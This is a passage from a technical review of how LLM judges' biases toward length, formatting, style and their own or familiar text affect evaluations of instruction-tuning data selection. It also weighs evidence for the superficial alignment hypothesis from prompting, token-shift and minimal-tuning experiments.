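Simple selection rules often match careful ones when an LLM judge scores the outputs, but fall behind when the outputs are checked against an answer key. IFD's opposite results on AlpacaEval and SQuAD are the clearest example. One possible reason for the gap is that judges reward a trait other than quality, and the simple rules select for it.

### A toy model of a biased judge

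Suppose a judge scores every answer by adding its quality and its length:

$$J = Q + L$$

Quality *Q* and length *L* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The top 1% of values from such a distribution average about 2.67. The table shows the results of three rules for keeping the top 1% of a pool.

| Keep the top 1% by | Rise in the judge's score | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
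| Quality | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Length | 2.67 | 0 |
| The judge's own score | 3.77 | 1.88 |

Selecting by length raises the judge's score exactly as much as selecting by quality, but leaves quality unchanged. Selecting by the judge's score raises that score the most. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so its top 1% average 2.67 × 1.41, or 3.77. Half of that rise comes from length, so the selected examples average about 1.9 on quality, compared with 2.67 for examples chosen by quality.

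Real quality scorers make mistakes, which makes the length rule look even better by comparison. If a scorer's ratings correlate at 0.5 with true quality and not at all with length, keeping its top 1% raises both quality and the judge's score by only 1.33. The length rule would then raise the judge's score twice as much without improving quality.

The model assumes that the judge gives length and quality equal weight, that the two are unrelated, and that a tuned model's answers take on the average quality and length of its training data. Real data probably break all three assumptions. In a pool like Alpaca, for instance, long answers are probably better on average than answers of a few words. With a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality, selecting by length would raise quality by 0.80, but the two rules would still tie, each raising the judge's score by 3.46. The tie depends on how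 much weight the judge gives to length, which researchers have tried to measure.

### Length, and how AlpacaEval corrects for it

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) varied the length of models' answers by prompting them for either as much detail as possible or a concise answer with all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the reference model. Its win rate, which is 50% by definition with the standard prompt, fell to 22.9% with the concise prompt and rose to 64.3% with the detailed one.

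To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. It predicts the probability that model *m* beats the reference model *b* on instruction *x*:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here θ is a model's general strength, and Δ is the length of its answer minus the length of the reference answer. The coefficient φ measures how much length matters, and the tanh function flattens out, so increasing an already large difference in length has little effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ, which affects some models more than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all 805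 instructions.

For example, suppose a model has a strength term of −0.5 and a length coefficient of 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference answers. Ignoring difficulty, its log-odds of winning are −0.5 + tanh(1), or 0.26, which gives a raw win rate of 57%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.5 and the win rate falls to 38%.

The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though with a p-value of 0.07. The table shows how much the prompts could still change the win rates (in %).

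| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, the correction removes most or all of the effect. For the June version of GPT-4 and for Claude 2.1, it only reduces a swing of 14 or 15 points to about 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the swing grows slightly. Dubois and colleagues measure the swings relative to the win rates, and by that measure they do shrink. Some of the remaining swing may be fair, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

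*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that length affected win rates even after they were corrected for length. A version of Llama-3-8B trained to write to a requested length had a length-controlled win rate of 23% to 29%, depending on the length requested. Many of the differences between data selection methods are smaller than this six-point gap.

The regression can also overcorrect for length. It estimates the effect of length separately for each model, using how that model's results vary across instructions. If a model's longer responses are also more useful, the regression attributes some of that usefulness to length and removes it from the model's score.

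The regression doesn't correct for formatting or a judge's preference for its own answers, although Dubois and colleagues point out that it could include terms for them. Arena-Hard has since adopted a similar correction for both style and length.

Neither kind of correction protects a benchmark from deliberate cheating. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. This shows that an answer with no quality can get a top score, but it doesn't explain why selecting by length works, because no ordinary training set would produce such an answer.

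### Style and correctness

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, looked beyond length by changing the instructions for Arena-Hard's judge to require a preference on each of five criteria as well as an overall preference. Four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) compared answers from a set of models, most of them tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. The table gives the average correlation between the models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores.

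| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A correlation of 0.999 means that the style scores and the overall scores are practically interchangeable, but it doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. Models that write clear and complete answers are often right as well, and correctness also correlates highly with the overall score. The judge may also form a general impression first and then repeat it when asked about style.

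A second experiment avoids this problem by changing one property at a time. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their best-scoring model, altered all of them in the same way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%. Compressing them as far as possible while keeping the factual claims lowered it by 63%. Making one important fact in each answer false lowered it by only 13%, and making the vocabulary repetitive lowered it by 8%.

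The changes differ in size, so the percentages don't directly measure how much weight the judge gives each one. Sarcasm affects every sentence of an answer, while the factual error affects only one. Many people would also reject an assistant that insulted them. Still, a false statement about something important deserves a penalty larger than 13%.

The judge may also have missed the errors. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs labelled to show which answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o mini agreed with the label on 68% of them, when guessing would give about 50%. A judge that can't tell which answer is right has little besides style to base its choice on. A low penalty for errors can therefore come from weak ability as well as from a preference for style, and only the ability should improve automatically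 as models get better.

Feuer and colleagues also compared whole benchmarks, using the scores of eight leading models. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.40 with HELM, Stanford's collection of tests with known answers. With only eight models, the 95% intervals are very wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.96 for the first correlation and −0.4 to 0.9 for the second. The comparison suggests that judge benchmarks and tests with known answers measure different things, but it is too imprecise to show how much they differ.

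### Predictable text

Perplexity could affect a judge's score in two ways. The tuned model may learn more easily from familiar text, as the rewriting experiments suggested, and the judge may also score familiar text higher.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the known tendency of LLM judges to prefer their own answers. They compared judges' verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs in which one answer was the judge's own. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote in 94.5% of cases when people had preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they had preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

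This measure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs and the other answer in 278. If they voted for the worse answer even 5% of the time, about 100 of those 278 votes would be mistakes, and a perfect judge would disagree with those mistakes.

To find the cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues used each judge to calculate the difference in perplexity between the two answers in a pair. They then compared how often the judge and people preferred the more predictable answer, the one with lower perplexity. This part of the study used open models because OpenAI's don't give the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Four of the six original open judges favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and so did the newer Llama models, including Llama 3.1. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written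 the predictable answer themselves. On this evidence, judges favour their own answers mostly because that text is the most predictable to them.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. Models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged answers from those families in 9,312 comparisons, and no model judged its own answers. A Qwen judge may favour Qwen answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Across all four families, support from a family's own judge was 6.7 points higher than support from the other judges.

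Answers from a judge's own family were also much more predictable to it, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of family shrank by 61%. They call this result descriptive. Models from one family also share habits of style and reasoning, and a measure of predictability would partly reflect those habits.

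*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses a control experiment to challenge the idea that judges prefer their own answers. When a judge has answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it, so it may choose between answers almost at random and sometimes favour its own wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured how often the judge preferred the replacement. They count as self-preference only how much more often the judge prefers its own answer than the replacement.

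With this control, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier studies, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, but only 4.9 points of that were specific to its own text. Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers a 22.3% chance, of which 11.9 points were specific to its own text. Larger judges may favor their own inferior answers less overall but have a stronger real bias toward their own text.

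Roytburg and colleagues' results are compatible with the perplexity explanation. Their replacement answers also came from language models, so they were probably fairly familiar to the judge. A general preference for familiar text would raise the scores of both the original and the replacement, and subtracting one score from the other would remove that effect.

This preference could inflate scores in studies of rewriting, because models tuned on model-written answers probably write text that is predictable to other models. In the SCAR experiment, for example, a Llama judge gave higher win rates after tuning on answers from Llama-2 models than after tuning on answers from GPT-3.5. The model being tuned was also a Llama, though, so the Llama-2 answers may have suited it as well as the judge. Repeating the test with judges from several families would help separate the two effects.

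### How judges have changed

Most of these measurements, and most of the data selection studies, used judges from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges are better at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with JudgeBench's labels on 67% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed on 96%.

Agreement with people has hardly moved. On MT-Bench comparisons in which people preferred one of the answers, GPT-4o agreed with them 83% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

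$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge and people agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, which the paper presents as a large correction to agreement rates of 79% to 85%. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because with two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The agreement rates leave out ties and the kappas apparently include them, so much of the gap may come from judges and people disagreeing about what counts as a tie.

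Evidence on length is harder to reconcile. Norman and colleagues found that the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers had a correlation below 0.011 with the verdict for every judge. That is surprisingly low, because better answers are often longer and even an unbiased judge should show some correlation.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another set, both answers had the same content, but one was in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other in plain prose. The table gives the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted answer minus the share against it, so 0 means no bias and 1 means that the judge always chose it. The last column gives Norman and colleagues' results for the same judges.

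| Judge | Padding | Markdown | Agreement with JudgeBench labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 | 67 |

Three of the five judges still preferred padding, including Llama 3.3, for which Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict. With only 50 pairs, the small negative scores for Claude and GPT-4o could be due to chance. All five judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version at least 88% of the time, so they weren't ignoring content.

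Markdown had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama. This could matter a great deal for data selection, since long answers and model rewrites often contain lists and headings. A judge with a low bias score is not necessarily a good one. GPT-4o was the least biased judge in the table but one of the worst at recognising correct answers.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. It runs the same bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each test changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers. The paper measures how many more verdicts change than when the judge gets the same prompt again.

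Position bias has almost disappeared. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padded answers, but all five 2026 judges penalised them, even when the padded answer was better.

Other biases are about as strong in the new judges as in the old ones, including reactions to an emotional tone or an invented citation. Averaged over twelve tests, the 2026 judges reacted wrongly in 8.6% to 11.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o and 14.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of those reactions may be reasonable, since padding makes an answer less clear and an invented source is a good reason to distrust it.

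On this evidence, padding training answers with redundant words would no longer raise a leading judge's scores. But the longest answers in a pool usually contain more detail as well as more words, and Lukassen and colleagues did not test whether judges still reward unrequested detail. Their prompt also told the judges to ignore length, which many benchmark prompts don't. In the H-MSAE experiments, also from 2026, adding more long conversations to a random sample still raised the judge's scores.

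Cheaper judges could bring some of the old biases back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation and cost about one thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 LLM judge. All eight showed position bias. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Developers who want to grade millions of training examples will be tempted to use these models.

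### Rubrics, panels and repeated runs

Rubric-based evaluation should leave less room for a judge's taste, because the judge decides whether an answer meets each of a list of specific criteria, such as "contains no commas". *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests this on IFEval and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. A program can check every verdict on both. The paper divides how often a judge passed its own failing answers by how often it passed failing answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

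On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, most of the results were significant. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 there, even though 97% of its verdicts were right, because the failing code it passed was disproportionately its own. This need not be favouritism, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging.

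Rubrics produced much less self-preference than direct comparison of two answers. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced it further but did not eliminate it. On HealthBench, whose rubrics for medical conversations are partly subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. But several judges, including both Llama models, scored their own answers more harshly than others'. Pombal and colleagues had no objective reference for these rubrics, so they used the majority vote of five judges.

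Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict is another common remedy, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that reasoning and larger judges both reduced harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found little sign that reasoning helps, and Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from more reasoning on IFEval.

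Combining remedies seems to work better. Soumik prompted judges to reason step by step and score five criteria, ran every comparison in both orders, and counted conflicting verdicts from the two orders as a tie. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

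Telling an LLM judge to prioritize accuracy may change its scores very little. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, first with the standard instructions and then with instructions that put accuracy first. The overall score changed by half a point. The judge may already have been giving accuracy heavy weight, or the new instructions may have had little effect on how it judged.

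When Yorke repeated the standard evaluation in the same study with nothing changed, 21.2% of the individual outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed, although the overall score moved by only about a point. A one-point shift can still matter in a crowded ranking. Three identical runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. The individual outcomes matter more when a developer uses them to choose training examples, because a fifth of the choices could change on a second run.

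### Where judges and people agree

A preference for long, well-organised answers can be reasonable. People share it, and an assistant is meant to be useful to people. AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected because the human annotators in its data showed similar biases. Zhao and colleagues' human raters also preferred the model tuned on the longest answers. If a question has several correct answers, it is sensible to prefer the one that explains more or is easier to read.

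In the toy model, this would mean that length is part of quality, at least up to a point. Some of the length rule's success would then reflect real gains in quality. The remaining bias would be the extra weight that judges give to length or format compared with people.

LLM judges do seem to value length and markdown more than people do. Removing the effect of length from GPT-4 Turbo's ranking made it agree better with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's voters. If GPT-4 Turbo had valued length exactly as much as the voters, the agreement should have worsened. For format, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the markdown and plain-text pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

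Human preference is also an imperfect standard. Someone comparing two answers on a website may not check the facts, and in Feuer and colleagues' comparison, Chatbot Arena's human votes had a correlation of only 0.68 with HELM. Some of the disagreement between LLM judges and answer keys therefore reflects what people like, and would remain even if a judge imitated human voters perfectly.

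## What fine-tuning teaches the model

Judges' preferences can't fully explain why simple selection rules do so well, because models trained on random samples also score reasonably well on tests with answer keys. Another possible explanation is that pretraining already supplies nearly everything a good answer needs, and fine-tuning only shows the model how to present it. Almost any sensible set of answers could show the model how to do this.

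This idea is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues propose that a model gains its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use in conversation with a person. A pretrained model can continue a question with more questions, a forum argument or a helpful reply. On this view, tuning teaches it to give the helpful reply.

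### From ties to the hypothesis

Results on data selection seem to support this. Suppose two methods each pick 1,000 examples from a pool, with few in common, and the two tuned models score the same. The two sets contain different facts and problems, but in both, every instruction gets a direct and complete reply. The gain presumably comes from this shared way of answering. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach it, the model could probably almost answer that way before tuning.

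But ties can have other causes, such as redundancy in the pool. If a pool held 50,000 worked problems in a notation the model had never seen, any 1,000 of them would teach the notation. Every selection method would then tie, even though the model had learned something new. A tie shows that the examples are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the model already knew what they teach.

Noise also produces ties, because many studies ran each method only once and could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two.

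The choice of examples also matters more than the argument assumes. Keeping the longest answers, for instance, left one model worse at medical questions than it was before tuning. Even Zhou and colleagues found that the data mattered when they tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets and had ChatGPT grade the results from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, and varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform how-to questions. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no improvement. So quality and variety seemed to matter and quantity didn't, at least to ChatGPT. (LIMA's own data later did worse than Alpaca's in the experiments of Harada and colleagues.)

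Ties between selection methods are therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis, but researchers can also test it directly. If tuning mostly teaches a manner of answering, a good prompt should bring it out without training, tuning should mainly change the words that carry style, and extra examples should soon stop helping.

### Prompting instead of tuning

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested the first prediction with a method called URIAL, which puts a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens before every request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The text describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. The answers respond to the question in a friendly way, list detailed points where that suits the question, and end with a short summary.

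GPT-4 scored the models on 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored their safety on 200 harmful ones. The table gives the average over all six qualities, out of 5.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL, three examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
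| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Prompting the two stronger base models with three examples worked better than their developers' own tuning. The style of the examples mattered, since Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written ones. But Lin and colleagues modelled their example answers on the habits of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and models from the same company did the scoring, so the judge may have been rewarding that style for its own sake.

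The result held up less well on newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who also tested the longest-answer rule, ran URIAL on MT-Bench with nine base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). Every base model had a lower average with URIAL than the developer's tuned version did. The gap was small for Llama-2-70B (7.11 against 7.20) but large for Llama-3-8B (5.75 against 7.86) and GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99).

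Much of the gap comes from the second turn of the conversation, which the three examples don't illustrate. The tuned versions had also gone through far more than a small round of SFT. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, using as few as 3 and as many as 4,000. With good data, the two methods performed almost equally on the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. What a model learns from tuning seems to carry over to new situations better than what it picks up from a prompt, even if it learns only a manner of conversing.

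Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success comes from its decoding settings, which always choose the most probable token and penalise repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. This makes the prompt less impressive but supports the hypothesis, because with those settings the base model could already follow instructions fairly well without examples.

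Small amounts of training can also improve specific behaviors. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single-turn examples, the share of excellent replies in ten test chats rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

### Which words tuning changes

To see what tuning changes, Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 instructions. The chat model answered each instruction, always choosing its most probable next token. For each token in the answer, the researchers gave the base model the instruction and the preceding tokens, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice.

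The chat model chose the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time, and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens the base model ranked lower were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which organise an answer, make it polite or introduce a refusal. The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried facts. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

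This fits the hypothesis, but the method probably understates what tuning does. About 45 tokens in a 200-token answer would differ from the base model's first choice. The base model is also given everything the chat model has written so far. If the chat model has just set up the right equation, the next line is easy to predict, even for a model that would have set up the wrong one.

Even if fine-tuning changes only a few of a model's words, the change may not be simple. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with chess. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which of the other 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes that the ability to reason may be less superficial than such token comparisons suggested.

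### Training without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues looked for the simplest change that makes a model follow instructions. They first trained models on LIMA's answers with the instructions removed, so the data didn't show which answer belonged to which request. They also trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem with a given title. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate (in %) on AlpacaEval against the same base model tuned on LIMA's instructions and answers. Equal models would score 50.

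| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Removing the instructions from the training data did surprisingly little harm. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this is because the base model already connects requests with suitable answers. Given an instruction from Alpaca, Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after normal instruction tuning. An untuned model still doesn't give the right answer, because it assigns a higher probability to other kinds of text than to any answer. Training on answers alone makes answer-like text more probable in general,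 and the model's existing ranking then favours the answer that fits the instruction.

Even a model fine-tuned on one narrow task can answer unrelated questions. A model trained only on poems, for example, still writes a sensible reply to a question about how US states got their names. The exception is the model trained on chess games, which responds to nearly every prompt with chess.

Hewitt and colleagues even got some instruction following without further training. They adjusted Llama-2-7B's predictions with three hand-written rules, which gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise words already used, and change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. The adjusted model won 24.4% of its comparisons.

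These experiments are the best evidence that following instructions, in the basic sense of giving a relevant reply, is easy to elicit from a pretrained model. The training data still matter, since win rates in the table range from 2% to over 43% depending on the data, and a model that wins 24% of comparisons still loses most of them. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its pretraining, so earlier exposure to such data probably doesn't explain the results, although ordinary web text does contain many questions with answers.

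In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained T5 models on task descriptions from which they had removed everything except the permitted outputs. These models did about as well as models trained on the full descriptions. On unseen classification tasks, with little training data, instruction tuning raised T5's accuracy from 30% to 43%, but a random baseline reached 42.6%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning which labels are allowed rather than from understanding the task.

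### Skills that keep improving

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from chat tests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with known answers or checkable rules instead. They tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following, or multi-hop questions (which need a chain of two facts). Performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

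$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this formula, multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplies the score by a fixed factor. If *b* were 5, for example, doubling the data would raise the score by 15%, and ten times the data would raise it by 58%. The gains never stop suddenly, but each further point takes more data than the last. (The formula can't hold forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

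Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes into types to separate style from skill. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling all the way to the full training set. The paper also points out that total mistakes track reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. This is weak support, less convincing than the continued fall in reasoning errors, because the two r² values for mathematics are close, at 0.98 and 0.93.

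They also tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and compared it with copies tuned on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o then judged the same answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 |
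| Multi-hop questions | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

On GSM8K, the task-tuned model must have been right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the questions, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answer on all but 15.6%. It therefore preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of all the questions. A researcher who used only these verdicts would have concluded that LIMA's 1,000 general examples taught mathematics better than 1,000 mathematics problems. The GSM8K training solutions are terse and full of odd symbols, which may be why GPT-4o so rarely preferred answers in that style. On multi-hop questions, it favoured the more accurate model.

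Fine-tuning can also add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After training on the facts, it answered 65%, though this is partly memorisation, because the training used the same questions. It answered only 37% of multi-hop questions, which require combining the new fact with another one. A copy first trained on older multi-hop questions reached 55%.

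That earlier training helped even more when the researchers put each new fact in the prompt. The model scored 71% on the combined questions with it and 34% without it. They see this as a sign that tuning taught the model to reason with new information. Some of the improvement may be more general, though, because a base model tuned on LIMA reached 48% with the facts in the prompt.

One result from this experiment favours the hypothesis. Before it had seen any of the news, the copy trained on older multi-hop questions answered 32% of the direct questions correctly, four times as many as the base model. That training contained no new facts, so the model must have been guessing better or using knowledge that the base model had but failed to express.

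Which examples to keep also depends on whether tuning must add knowledge. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that a model may give a training token a low probability because the token is a poor choice, or because the model lacks the knowledge that tuning is supposed to teach. A filter that keeps only predictable text removes text of both kinds. This does little harm if the model only needs to learn a manner of answering, but it could remove the examples that teach a new skill.

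### Imitating a stronger model

Training on a stronger model's answers shows that style alone can earn high ratings. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

After tuning, the models were very good at sounding like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. Tuning raised this to 81%, about the same as ChatGPT itself on a second try (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

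Their accuracy did not improve. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scores 31. The last column shows models tuned on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test.

| LLaMA size | Untuned | ChatGPT conversations | Questions like the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

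Format may explain part of both changes, as it did on SQuAD, because this test also requires an exact match to a short phrase. But it can't explain why training on ChatGPT's conversations didn't improve results on any benchmark the researchers tried, including programming and multiple-choice questions.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that light tuning mostly helps the model use what it knows. This agrees with the hypothesis about where knowledge comes from. But they also found that human raters mistook a change of style for a gain in ability, which undermines the early evidence for the hypothesis, because LIMA's favourable comparisons with GPT-4 also relied on human raters.

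### Examples that teach a rule

Other studies have found that models tuned with SFT memorise their training task and fail when it changes slightly, while models trained with reinforcement learning generalise. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of that failure to the training examples. It used a card game about combining numbers to make 24 and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

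Researchers trained models on about 4,000 moves in the puzzle game Sokoban, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then tested the models with a prompt that changed the commands so that, for instance, 1 meant up and 2 meant down. Success on this test rose briefly during training, then fell to almost zero. When the researchers kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old commands, success was nearly as high as on the original task. The models could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training.

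The remedy was to vary the commands by replacing them with four random words in every training example and explaining in the prompt what each word meant. Models trained this way handled new commands and did about as well as before on the original ones.

Models trained only on correct moves did much worse when the puzzles had larger grids or a second box. Training on worked reasoning helped considerably on these harder puzzles, and combining it with varied prompts matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the worked reasoning came from a Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, so SFT may have passed on a skill first learned through reinforcement learning.

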